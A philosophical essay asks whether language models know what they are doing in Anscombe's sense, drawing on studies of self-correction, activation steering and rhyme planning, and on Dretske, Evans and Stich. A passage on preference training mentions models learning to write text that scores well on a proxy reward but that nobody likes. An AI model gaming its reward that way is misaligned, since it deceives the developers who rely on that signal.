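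But nobody has observed anything that favors margarine. The "evidence" only measures how good it would be for the sentence to end that way, so it is much more like the diner's reasons for having soup than a weather forecaster's data. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) calls the factor a "pseudo-likelihood", which seems fair. Both readings give the same probabilities, so we can't use the formula to choose between them. Anscombe's question is a better way to choose, because the training compares the model's own words with a standard for what to write.

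Other people set that standard. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* explains that the formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from a check that an answer is correct. For preferences, developers usually train a second model to predict which of two texts a person would choose. People don't always choose the same text. Korbak and colleagues cite figures from three projects. Annotators agreed with one another 68% of the time in the first and 72% in the second, and with the researchers 77% of the time in the first and 63% in the third. The preference model is also only a proxy, and a language model can learn to write text that scores well but that nobody likes. The developers would then say that the reward was wrong, as a wife might say her shopping list was wrong if her husband bought exactly what was on it and it wasn't what she needed.

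A standard learned from someone else can still be one's own. Children learn how to lay a table from their parents and later move a misplaced fork when nobody is watching. The reward function is also absent when people use a finished model, so one can see what the model does about its mistakes without that function.

### Errors in the model's own turn

Ken Tsui built a test for this. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer. In the simplest case, the user asks for 1 + 1. If the user's message also contains "The answer is 3", the model objects and gives the right answer. If the same words begin the model's turn, it simply stops there. Tsui used 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 school mathematics problems with errors that GPT-4.1 had inserted, and 448 problems with errors that language models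 had really made. He measured the difference as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in model's turn})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in user's turn})}$$

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering. For Llama 3.1 8B on the school problems it was 97.1%, so the model recovered from an error in its own turn only about 3% as often as from the same error in the user's turn. These models have the knowledge to correct the errors. When Tsui added "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3%.

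The errors in the "model's turn" were prefilled, not made by the model, so they don't show that models miss two thirds of their own mistakes. Similarly, a person who fails to notice that someone has altered her shopping list hasn't failed to correct her own shopping. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as if a user had written them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The rest may have been beyond their ability, so this is a minimum for how many they could have caught. Moving an error to the user's message also gives the model a new turn in which to reply, and the design can't separate the effect of the new turn from the effect of the error's apparent author.

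Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, kept more of the situation fixed. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's private reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. In other runs they also repeated the claim, byte for byte, as a user message, a tool output or an entry in the system's memory. They tested 12 combinations of model and subject, each with 30 problems on which the model had failed to correct the error without an audit. Repeating the claim under an outside label raised the rate at which models explicitly rejected it by 23 to 93 percentage points, and the rise was significant in 10 of the 12 combinations. In mathematics, Llama 3.3 70B never rejected the claim when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but rejected it in 86.7% of cases when it also appeared in memory. With a different model, Qwen2.5 72B, repeating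 the claim inside the reasoning helped very little, so the label matters, not just the repetition.

Chen and colleagues counted a correction only if the model named the error. Often the model worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong one, and changing the label made little difference to final answers. For practical knowledge, correcting an error seems to matter more than naming it. The shopper who puts the margarine back has corrected his performance even if he doesn't tell anyone. Another of their results is harder to explain away. On mathematics problems it had solved correctly, Qwen2.5 72B adopted a false claim from its own reasoning about 83% of the time under a neutral prompt, and at most 3.3% of the time when the same claim came from outside.

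### Repeating mistakes and recovering from them

A model can also use its own mistakes as evidence of what to write next. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up one by one. The researchers then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong. They scored each new step by whether the model added the correct number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier error didn't automatically make a new step count as a mistake. Even so, the more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters had the same problem.

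This is a good way to predict text but a terrible way to add up. If the last 50 totals are full of mistakes, the text probably comes from someone who is bad at sums, so the next total will probably be wrong too. Sinha and colleagues found that earlier mistakes stopped making Qwen3 models more error-prone when the models reasoned before answering, even if every earlier total was wrong. They suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to succeed at the task rather than continue the context. But the models' earlier reasoning was also missing from the history, and their new reasoning didn't refer to the earlier totals. The models may have avoided repeating the mistakes only because they didn't use those totals.

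Models sometimes interrupt themselves as well. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) added a fixed pattern to a model's activations at every token to push it off the subject. They asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probabilities while pushing it toward the topic of human body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a fair explanation of probability. The model started again in 7.4% of answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. Without the interference, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials.

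A control experiment shows that we can explain this without supposing that the model monitored its activations and noticed the interference. The researchers put the off-topic openings into the turn of a model they weren't interfering with, and it started again more often, in 7% to 13.5% of cases, against 2% to 3% in the matching runs with interference. The model only needs to read the text, like the guest who counts the places at the table. If Schwenkler is right about observation, though, needing to read the text isn't a serious objection. The shopper also has to look at the packet before he puts it back, and he is still correcting what he is doing. The low rate is a bigger worry, since over 90% of the time the model carried on about body positions or another topic the researchers had chosen.

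After a restart, something more than the text may affect what the model writes next. McKenzie and colleagues scored the continuation's relevance while the interference went on. Relevance averaged 8.7 with no on-topic text to continue from, 30.4 after an on-topic passage of matching length, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. They can't tell whether the model was resisting the interference or whether a correction simply guides what follows better than an ordinary passage does.

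Latent reasoning models work through a problem in their activations before they write anything, so they can revise an answer without the revision appearing in the text. This is closer to changing one's mind before acting than to correcting a performance. Researchers can read off which answer is ahead at each step. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) counts a reversal when one answer leads for at least three steps in a row and a different one later does the same and wins. Reversals happened in 32% of cases, and accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the others. In 72% of reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in wording to the question, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

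### "Just" predicting the next token

People who hold that a language model is "just" a next-token predictor could accept all these results. Tsui found that common training sets for models that don't reason contain almost no words such as "wait" or "hold on", while sets written by reasoning models contain many. He briefly trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models, using ordinary prediction without any reward, and the blind spot shrank by 76%. So a model can learn to correct itself by predicting text in which writers correct themselves. When McKenzie and colleagues trained the same model on invented examples of restarts, it started again more often, but the proportion of restarts that improved the answer didn't rise.

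Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that calling a language model "just" a next-token predictor confuses levels, because at the level where a model predicts tokens, a person predicts her next sensory input. People have practical knowledge, so being a predictor at that level can't rule out having it.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, argue from the history of two products. Play-Doh was a wallpaper cleaner until children began playing with it and its makers added colors and molds to turn it into a toy. WD-40 was made to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the company doesn't seem to have changed the formula for that purpose, so Grzankowski et al. think it is still just a water displacer. A pretrained model that somebody uses to write advertisements is like WD-40. Once developers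 train it to give good answers, it is like Play-Doh, and a bad answer fails at what the model is for, even if it predicts text well.

*Foom & Doom 2* gives a reason to think this later training changes less than it seems to. In its admittedly invented example, a network with random weights has a chance of $10^{-50}$ of proving a difficult theorem. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, human or AI feedback to 1%, and training on checkable answers to 30%. Measured in orders of magnitude, nearly all the improvement comes from imitation during pretraining, and the rest comes from favoring some of the patterns the model already had. In the butter example, likewise, a reward can raise the probability of margarine from 0.259 to 0.721, but a token whose old probability was exactly zero would stay at zero whatever the reward.

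Some experimental evidence supports this too. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a pattern in the activations of the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. Adding this pattern to a reasoning model built from Llama makes that model go back and reconsider, but adding it to the pretrained model has no such effect. Learning to reason seems to have given a new use to a pattern the network already contained.

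This is evidence about where the ability came from, not about what it is now for. Aquinas's builder may have learned everything he knows about foundations before he had any thought of building. But the Play-Doh argument also has a limit. Dried-out Play-Doh is a bad toy only by the standards of the people who make it and play with it, and it does nothing to soften itself, whereas a reasoning model that recovers from a wrong sum without being told to does act on its mistake. Tsui's 5,306 examples show that the model could have picked up this habit from text in which a correction was simply what came next.

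## Whether a distribution over tokens says what is being done

When a reasoning model goes back and fixes a wrong sum, it is at the same time producing tokens, adding numbers and answering a question. On the formal-cause reading, an agent's practical knowledge supplies the descriptions under which she acts intentionally. So if a model's output distribution is practical knowledge of this kind, it should determine whether the model is adding numbers or only printing digits.

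### The pump and the translation

In Anscombe's *Intention*, a man is moving his arm up and down, working a pump, replenishing a house's water supply and poisoning the people who live there. If you ask why he is moving his arm, he can answer that he is pumping. If you ask why he is pumping, he can answer that he is replenishing the water supply, and so on. Anscombe calls this series of descriptions the A–D order. Each description after the first gives his intention in doing what the previous one describes. She argues that he is performing one action with four descriptions. He is also contracting certain muscles, but that isn't in the series, because he may have no idea which muscles they are.

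A model that translates seems to have a similar series. Suppose a user designing a food package asks for the German for "energy content", and the model begins to write *Energieinhalt*, which takes three tokens.

| | The man at the pump | The model |
|---|---|---|
| A | moving his arm up and down | emitting a token |
| B | working the pump | writing the word *Energieinhalt* |
| C | replenishing the water supply | translating the label |
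| D | poisoning the inhabitants | helping the user |

All four descriptions of the model may be true without forming a series of intentions. The pipes and the contaminated source help make it true that the man is poisoning people, and they would do so even if he knew nothing about the poison. The descriptions of his action form an A–D order because he does each thing to do the next.

The output distribution covers only the first row. The first token of *Energieinhalt* could also begin *Energiekrise* ("energy crisis"). Even if the model is certain to write *Energieinhalt*, it could be translating a label, copying one, or giving an example of a long German word, and the probabilities could be the same in all three cases.

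### "I can" and "I cannot"

An output distribution can leave open what a model is doing. Suppose a user asks for help with something risky, and the model has only three possible replies: "I can help", with a probability of 0.5; "I cannot help", with 0.4; and "Sorry", with 0.1. If each word is one token, the first output distribution gives "I" a probability of 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and "Sorry" a probability of 0.1, which doesn't distinguish helping from refusing.

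Two other models could have the same first output distribution as the original model. One writes "I can help" with a probability of 0.9 and "Sorry" with 0.1. The other writes "I cannot help" with a probability of 0.9 and "Sorry" with 0.1. Since the first nearly always helps and the second never does, nobody could tell from that distribution alone whether a model was going to help.

In general, the probability of a first token $v$ is a sum over every way $c$ of continuing the reply to its end:

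$$p(v) = \sum_c p(vc)$$

The sum discards the differences between the continuations. If $H$ is the set of replies that count as helping, the probability that the model helps is

$$P(H) = \sum_v p(v)\,P(H \mid v)$$

The first output distribution gives $p(v)$ but not $P(H \mid v)$. In the example, $P(H \mid \text{Sorry})$ is 0, but $P(H \mid \text{I})$ could be anything from 0 to 1, so the probability of helping could be anything from 0 to 0.9. How much the first distribution leaves undetermined depends on the wording. If the only possible replies were "Yes" and "No", it would show which was more likely, but not what the model was agreeing to do.

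The weights and the prompt fix how likely the model is to help, but no single output distribution contains that probability. In the example, the next pass supplies the missing figures. Once the sampler has drawn "I", the original model gives "can" a probability of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.556, and "cannot" about 0.444. Multiplying these by 0.9, the probability of "I", gives back the original 0.5 and 0.4. Real replies branch at every token, so the probability of helping has to be totalled over all the branches.

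There may also be nothing to know yet. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) points out that a model doesn't start out committed to any particular set of beliefs, because information about the speaker enters the text gradually, as the sampler draws each token. That fits the original model, which resembles someone who says "I..." while still making up her mind. It doesn't fit the other two models. Once either has written "I", only one reply is possible, but the first distribution doesn't show which.

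Even the probabilities of complete replies would not specify what is being done in giving a reply. "I can help" could be an offer, a translation of "Je peux aider" or a line in a play, but a distribution over strings gives the sentence one probability without distinguishing these cases.

### Looking above the level of the token

A defender of the model can reply that people don't have practical knowledge of their muscle contractions either. In section 30 of *Intention*, Anscombe argues against pushing a person's intention back to whatever starts her movements, and writes that the only description of an action the agent clearly knows may be of something at a distance from her. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks 2004) gives the examples of shooting a basketball and swimming the butterfly, which people can do with very little idea of how they do it. If tokens are like muscle contractions,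 we should look for the model's knowledge in a state that represents what it is writing, rather than in a list of tokens.

This is a good reply, but it no longer relies on the output distribution. It also needs evidence that such states exist and affect the tokens. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic looked for them in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. They trained a second network to imitate part of the model's computation with 30 million "features", units that often respond to one recognizable thing, such as a word, a sound or a topic. This let them trace which features had contributed to a word and test the result by changing those features in the original model.

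In one experiment, researchers asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Largely the same features were active in all three languages, including a group for giving opposites. When the researchers replaced this group with features for giving synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model produced a synonym in the right language each time. So the activations contain something that corresponds to the operation the model is carrying out, which nobody could infer from a high probability for the word "large". However, the replacement features had to be about six times as strong as normal, and identifying an operation does not show that the model has a purpose in carrying it out.

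### Planning a rhyme

A better test of purpose is whether a model chooses some words for the sake of others. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they traced the word "rabbit" back, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. They had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line. The sound of "grab it" had activated features for the rhyme, which in turn activated features for words that fitted it.

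The researchers then changed the plan. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model became much more likely to end the line with "habit". When they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green" from another poem, it could end the line with "green". This worked only at the line break. They also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases.

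The words in between changed as well. In the original line, the "rabbit" features had promoted features for making comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote a line that suited its new ending, "His hunger was a powerful habit". So it had originally written "like" partly because the line was going to end in "rabbit". This is much closer to the A–D order than anything in an output distribution, because the model writes "like a" to get to "rabbit", and "rabbit" to complete the rhyme.

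The injected words often spoiled the poem, which is a reason for caution. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model with "green" injected wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme. A poet who noticed she was heading for "green" would look for another word, just as the man at the pump would look for fresh poison. It may be unfair to expect this of the model, since the researchers were forcing the word on it and may have overridden whatever would normally reject a bad ending. Still, the injections only show that the planned word controls the words leading up to it. The evidence that the model picks the word for the sake of the rhyme comes from the case without injection, where the rhyme features activated "rabbit".

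Nothing in the experiment suggests that the model has a thought such as "I will write 'like a' in order to reach 'rabbit'", but Anscombe wouldn't require one. She thought that practical reasoning, set out in full, describes an order among the things people do, and that it would be absurd to treat it as a description of what goes on in their minds. It is harder to tell whether the "rabbit" features represent rabbits, the word "rabbit" or the fact that the model is going to write it, and only the last would be about what the model is doing.

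The result also comes from a favorable selection of cases. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tools missed some plans. They estimate that their tracing method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### Do other models write toward a word?

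Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard. They count a model as planning only if a state that represents a future word causes the model both to write that word and to write something earlier that prepares for it. Reading a future word from the activations isn't enough, since one could do that with a model that always wrote the same word. Nor is it enough for the state to cause the future word. A model may represent "Austin" while it is writing "The capital of Texas is", but it doesn't need to know the answer to write "is".

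They tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", so the model has to choose "an" because of a word it hasn't written yet. The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it. Features for "accountant" were active before the article, and removing them made the correct "an" less likely. Boosting these features had much less effect when the researchers froze the rest of the network's features, so the effect depended largely on other features that prepare the article, not simply on "accountant" and "an" often going together. The "accountant" features themselves seemed to represent the word in general, whether or not the model was planning to write it.

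The results for couplets were less impressive. Hanna and Ameisen weakened the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different rhyme. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The earlier words in the second line also changed, but they didn't lead up to the new rhyme. When the researchers removed the last word of each line and steered the model toward the new rhyme, it was no more likely to produce that rhyme after the altered line than after the original. The models seemed to write most of the line with little planning and then retrieve the rhyme near the end.

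Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion with a different test. They took second lines that models had written, removed the last word and the whole first line, and had the model finish what was left, so nothing in the text showed that there was a rhyme to complete. All 23 models they tested, including several from the Qwen-3 family, still produced the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written while the researchers steered the model toward a different rhyme led to that rhyme about as often.

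This is probably the better test of whether the earlier words prepare for the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model toward the new rhyme while comparing the two lines, which might have hidden a small advantage for the altered one. But a line can pass the test because of its last few words. If it ends with "in the", "night" is a likely completion. Hanna and Ameisen found some local planning like this in the largest Qwen model. In one of the models that Maar and colleagues studied closely, information about the rhyme mostly affected words toward the end of the line. So there is good evidence that models prepare for a rhyme over a short phrase, but the evidence that they do so over a whole line comes mainly from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

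Ma and Rui (2026) show in *Where's the Plan?* how easily one could mistake stored information for a plan. In the largest models they tested from three families, they could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. Replacing those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Those two models relied instead on the last word of the first line, a bit like a poet who looks back at the page for the rhyme she needs. She is still rhyming on purpose, but if she also has a note of the rhyme and never consults it, the note plays no part in her rhyming.

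All these models are small by current standards, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning improved with size, so larger models may well plan further ahead.

### Whether models intend anything

Even a plan that shapes a whole line would be an intention only if models can have intentions, and philosophers disagree about that. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) tries to be as generous to models as possible, so he adopts a theory on which a system has whatever beliefs and desires we need to attribute to it to predict what it does. He asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac was married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then worked out that Balzac wasn't in Rome that day and said which town a fan should visit to see where he married. Frankish thinks we could have predicted these answers only by crediting ChatGPT with a belief about the wedding.

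He is much less willing to attribute desires to a model. People inform and warn one another because they are social creatures with needs, and a model has no needs that informing anyone would meet. He therefore gives it a single basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game, in which the player must produce replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation. A chess computer similarly wants only to play chess. On this view, a model makes moves in the game but never asserts, advises or warns.

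Frankish rejects the alternative that the model's goal is to predict the next word. That view would require us to attribute a huge number of detailed beliefs about word sequences to the model, and we would predict its replies no better than if we knew how it was designed. So he also thinks the token is the wrong level of description. In the translation example, he could accept that the model is intentionally writing a suitable reply, but not that it is intentionally helping the user.

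Frankish's case for a single desire depends on models doing nothing but chat. He attributes more desires to people because what they say is connected with everything else they do. But models now edit files and run programs. If a model keeps revising its code until the tests pass, we can most easily predict its next step by supposing that it wants them to pass. Frankish allows for further desires that serve the chat game, but if that game includes repairing software, it is no longer just chat.

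Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that models lack the intentions that words need to have meaning. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", her intention determines whether she means the animal or the sports equipment, even if every listener thinks she means the other. They argue that a model encodes "bat" the same way for both, and that at most it intends to predict a token. If they are right, the model in the translation example isn't translating anything, since its German word has no meaning.

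The claim about encoding is true only of the embedding. By the later layers, the activations for "bat" can differ greatly between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also describe implicit intentions as connections between inner representations and behavior. The "rabbit" features at the line break have such a connection to a word several tokens later. This connection may not be enough for an intention to talk about rabbits, but it is more than an intention to predict the next token.

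Their argument about sampling is stronger. Sita may choose between several ways of giving someone directions that all express the same thing, but a sampler can draw from tokens that lead to opposite answers, such as "can" and "cannot". Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to help can still refuse intentionally, because she adopts the result and acts on it. Andreas argues that a model's later text has to fit what the sampler has already drawn, so a model might acquire an intention to refuse only after "cannot" appears, in which case the intention couldn't explain why it wrote "cannot".

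Hattiangadi and Schoubye also discuss Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen's argument that words can keep their public meaning when a model uses them, because the model learned them from a community that used them that way. For example, someone whose only belief about the mathematician Peano is false can still refer to him by name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a speaker has to intend to use a name as others do, and that general deference doesn't settle which sense of "bat" she means. But even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, it doesn't follow that a model knows what it is doing, since sentences can be meaningful without such knowledge, as those in a printed phrasebook are.

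In *Conceptualizing Agency*, Zhang and Varshney apply Anscombe's account to AI. They argue that the question "Why?" implies somebody else who can understand and challenge the answer, and that AI can't take part in this exchange because it isn't conscious. They assume this without argument. Their requirement is also stricter than Anscombe's, since she ascribed intentions to animals, which can't explain their reasons to anyone.

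Their main concern is what AI does to the practical knowledge of the people who use it. If an artist has an AI tool shade part of a drawing and someone asks why he shaded it that way, he can only answer that the tool did it. They contrast this with a ship's crew, where a sailor can haul a rope without knowing the whole plan because the captain knows it. The user's knowledge can likewise make what happens the translation of a label, and perhaps the model needs to know that description no more than a pencil does. But the user asked because he doesn't know the German, so his knowledge can't explain why the model is writing *Energieinhalt* rather than some other word.

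## Whether computing an output is knowing it

Something in the model must explain why it writes *Energieinhalt*, but many things explain their own results without knowing anything about them.

Suppose a gambler loads a die so that it lands on six half the time and on each of the other numbers a tenth of the time. The weight causes these results. If we read the weight as a forecast that gives six a probability of 0.5, the forecast is also perfectly calibrated, for the same reason that a language model's distribution is calibrated at T = 1. The roll in a player piano also sets a standard for the notes it causes, but neither the roll nor the die knows anything.

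A model's probabilities depend on the text so far, whereas a die's are always the same, but a collection of dice can reproduce this dependence. Imagine a rack with a separate die for every possible text. Each die has one side for every token and is loaded to match the model's probabilities for that text. An attendant finds the die for the text so far, throws it, writes down the token and moves on to the die for the longer text. This procedure produces the same texts as the model with the same frequencies, yet the rack knows no more than a single die does. So if the model knows what it is writing and the rack doesn't, their output distributions can't explain the difference, because they are the same.

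The difference would have to lie in how the model arrives at its probabilities. Nobody could build the rack, since with Llama's vocabulary the texts of 100 tokens alone would need more than $10^{510}$ dice. The largest Llama 3.1 model covers them all with 405 billion weights, so it can't treat each text separately. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, speculate that compressing so much text into so few weights could lead a model to recover some of the processes that produced the text, including the physical events that people were writing about. (This is the philosopher L.A. Paul, not the Paul who wrote about the two gardeners.)

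### The soprano and the glass

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the example of a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass would have shattered even if she had sung nonsense. By contrast, when knowledge guides what someone does, what the person knows has to affect the action, as when a shopper puts back the margarine because he knows he is supposed to be buying butter.

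It isn't obvious how the meaning of a language model's activations could help to cause its output. *It Is What You Think* quotes Dretske's description of the usual view among materialists, that even if events in the brain have meanings, those meanings don't help to explain the events' effects. The same worry applies to the model. Its activations have their effects because the network multiplies and adds them, and it would do the same sums if they represented nothing.

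*Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig, 1993) describes Dretske's solution, which distinguishes two kinds of cause. When the temperature in a house falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit, the thermostat turns on the heater. The fall in temperature triggers this, but the thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine because of how somebody wired it, which Dretske calls a structuring cause. He thinks learning wires animals in a similar way. Suppose some state in an animal's brain occurs only when there is food nearby, and learning connects the state to approaching *because* it indicates food. The state then has the function of indicating food, and what it indicates helps explain why it makes the animal approach.

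Training a network fits this reasonably well. If a pattern in the activations tends to occur when the text mentions the Eiffel Tower, pretraining will strengthen its effect on "Paris", because "Paris" often comes next in such texts. The pattern then promotes "Paris" because of what it occurred with during training. The weight in the die has no such history, since it indicated nothing before the gambler put it there. Strictly, Dretske requires that a sign never occur without what it indicates. Few patterns in a network would meet this requirement, but one could relax it.

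Practical knowledge would need a more specific history, in which training gave a state its role because the state indicated what the model itself was writing. Pretraining can't supply this history, because the text is always someone else's. If the model learned to plan its rhymes during pretraining, the "rabbit" state at the line break was useful because it indicated how another writer's line would end. A state could get its role by indicating what the model will write only when developers train the model on its own output. On Dretske's theory, that later training could therefore change what a state is about even if it adds little to what the model can do.

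Ludwig raises three objections to Dretske's theory. Someone who had existed for only five minutes could still act for reasons, although she would have almost no history of learning. Beliefs also don't lead to fixed types of behavior. If I believe you have insulted me, I might insult you back, plot your downfall or do nothing, depending on what else I believe and want. The deepest objection is that, on Dretske's account, a state comes to mean food only once learning has connected it to approaching, because only then does it have the function of indicating food. Its meaning therefore can't explain how the connection came about. The connection formed because the state was correlated with food before it meant anything.

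The last objection seems right, but a defender of the model doesn't need all of Dretske's theory. Even if the explanation lies in past correlations rather than in meaning as such, the model still differs from the die and the soprano's words. The point about insults is harder to answer, because a state that only raised the probability of "Paris" would be very unlike a belief.

### One state behind many outputs

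The philosopher Gareth Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One speaker has learned the hundred sentences separately. Another has learned the twenty words and how to combine them. They understand the same sentences, but if an injury destroys what the second speaker has learned about one name, she loses all ten sentences that contain it. The first speaker could lose any one sentence and keep the rest. On Evans's view, only the second speaker has tacit knowledge of what the name means, and she can have it without being able to state it.

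The player-piano roll is like the first speaker. A pianist who knows that a piece is in G major plays F sharp wherever an F is written, and if she forgot the key she would get every one of them wrong. The roll has a separate hole for each F sharp, so changing one hole would change only that note. Similarly, reloading one die in the rack would change what happens after only one text.

The philosopher Martin Davies turned this idea into a set of conditions in 1990, and Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies them to language models. Take a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". To know tacitly that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, it has to meet three conditions:

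1. Its inputs and outputs represent something, as words do.
2. A single inner mechanism leads from all the different sentences about the Eiffel Tower to "Paris". Davies calls this causal systematicity.
3. Those sentences share some property inside the network that engages the mechanism.

Davies thought that neural networks fail the third condition. A network might represent "coffee" by one pattern in "drinking coffee" and a slightly different one in "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs would share nothing that could trigger the same mechanism. Budding relaxes the condition to require only that inputs with similar meanings have similar embeddings, since the network can then process them in similar ways. She may be conceding more than she has to, because a token has the same embedding wherever it appears, which gives sentences that share a word the kind of common element Davies wanted. The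 weaker condition is needed mainly for paraphrases that use different words.

Budding's evidence that a model meets the second condition comes from experiments Kevin Meng and colleagues ran in 2022 on GPT-J, an early language model. They corrupted the network's activations until it no longer completed a sentence correctly, then restored them a few at a time to see which ones brought the correct answer back. This pointed to feedforward steps in the middle layers. They then changed the weights there so that the model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The change also affected reworded versions of the sentence, but mostly didn't affect unrelated facts. If the network had memorized each sentence separately, changing one would not have changed the others.

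Budding calls this evidence compelling but preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over, and some affected facts they shouldn't have. Peter Hase and colleagues also found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well as edits where Meng's method had located the fact. An edit can therefore change what the network outputs about a fact without being made where the fact is stored. This makes the edits better evidence that sentences about the Tower share a route through the network than that the network stores the fact at one point along that route.

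Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in any stronger sense. The conditions for tacit knowledge are easy to meet. A currency converter that stores one exchange rate and uses it for every amount seems to meet them all, yet few people would say it knows much about money. Tacit knowledge does distinguish a language model from a rack of dice, but many ordinary gadgets differ from the rack in the same way.

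### Cut off from other beliefs

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, gives a reason to think that such states fall short of belief, and calls them subdoxastic. For instance, people can tell whether a sentence is grammatical without being able to give the rule. In one experiment he describes, men saw two photographs of the same woman, one retouched to make her pupils larger. They found her more attractive in that one, but generally couldn't find any difference between the pictures. Something in them had registered the size of her pupils, but it would be odd to say they believed her pupils were larger.

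Stich finds two differences between these states and beliefs. People can normally report what they believe, and beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help someone reach almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. Evans made much the same point. A rat that has learned to avoid a poisoned food uses what it has learned only to avoid that food, while a person who believes that something is poisonous can also warn the neighbors or, like the man at the pump, put it in someone's water.

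Some of what language models store seems to combine fairly freely with other things they store. Budding describes a network edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, which then wrote that people walking to the tower would pass the Brandenburg Gate. The edit didn't include that detail, so the new location must have combined with something the network already stored about Berlin. This is only weak evidence of inference, though, because an edit that just made every word connected with Berlin more likely could have the same effect. Frankish's conversation about Balzac is better evidence, since ChatGPT had to combine where Balzac was on a certain day with the fact that nobody can be in two towns at once.

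Stich's objection is stronger against states that might be about the model's own writing. A shopper who knows he is buying butter can conclude that he will need bread, that he should go home before the butter melts, and that his wife will be pleased. The "rabbit" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku have known effects only on the words that lead up to "rabbit". For these features to be knowledge that the line will end with "rabbit", the model would have to be able to use them for other purposes too, such as choosing a title for the poem or warning a user who dislikes rabbits.

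Stich's discussion of the photographs suggests that asking a model what it is doing may not show whether it already knew. If someone asked the men about the woman's pupils, some of them might notice the difference, but Stich thinks the question would then have led them to form a new belief rather than revealed one they already had. A model that correctly describes what it is doing may likewise have worked it out only when asked.

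It is also possible to be able to report something without being able to reason with it. A blog post with the same title as Stich's paper, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes an imaginary person who is ready to judge that a certain principle of grammar is true, and who believes that if it is true then Chomsky is mistaken, but who has no tendency to infer that Chomsky is mistaken. Similarly, a model could state its own plans accurately without the statement affecting anything it went on to write. This would count against practical knowledge more than the reverse would, because a plan that guides the writing but can't be reported at least helps to produce the text.

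### Skill and its exercise

Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something doesn't consist in having facts in mind. On that view, one could think of the weights as a skill and a forward pass as its exercise. Perhaps we should then look for the knowledge in the forward pass itself, rather than in a state that represents what the model is doing.

Yildirim and Paul credit language models with something like this, which they call "instrumental knowledge", the ability to perform tasks across a wide range of subjects. They also show how narrow such an ability can be. They asked GPT-4 ten times whether it was easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it was right every time. When they replaced "ball" with "sphere" and "box" with "cube", it was wrong eight times out of ten. GPT-4 is several generations old, so this result doesn't show what current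 models can do, but changing the words in this way is a good test of whether a skill concerns balancing things or only the usual words for them.

Even a perfect skill isn't knowledge that one is exercising it. The network does the same kind of computation at each word of the user's message as it does when writing its own reply, although the program doesn't need predictions of words that are already there. If a forward pass were practical knowledge just because it exercised a skill with words, the model would have practical knowledge of what the user was typing.

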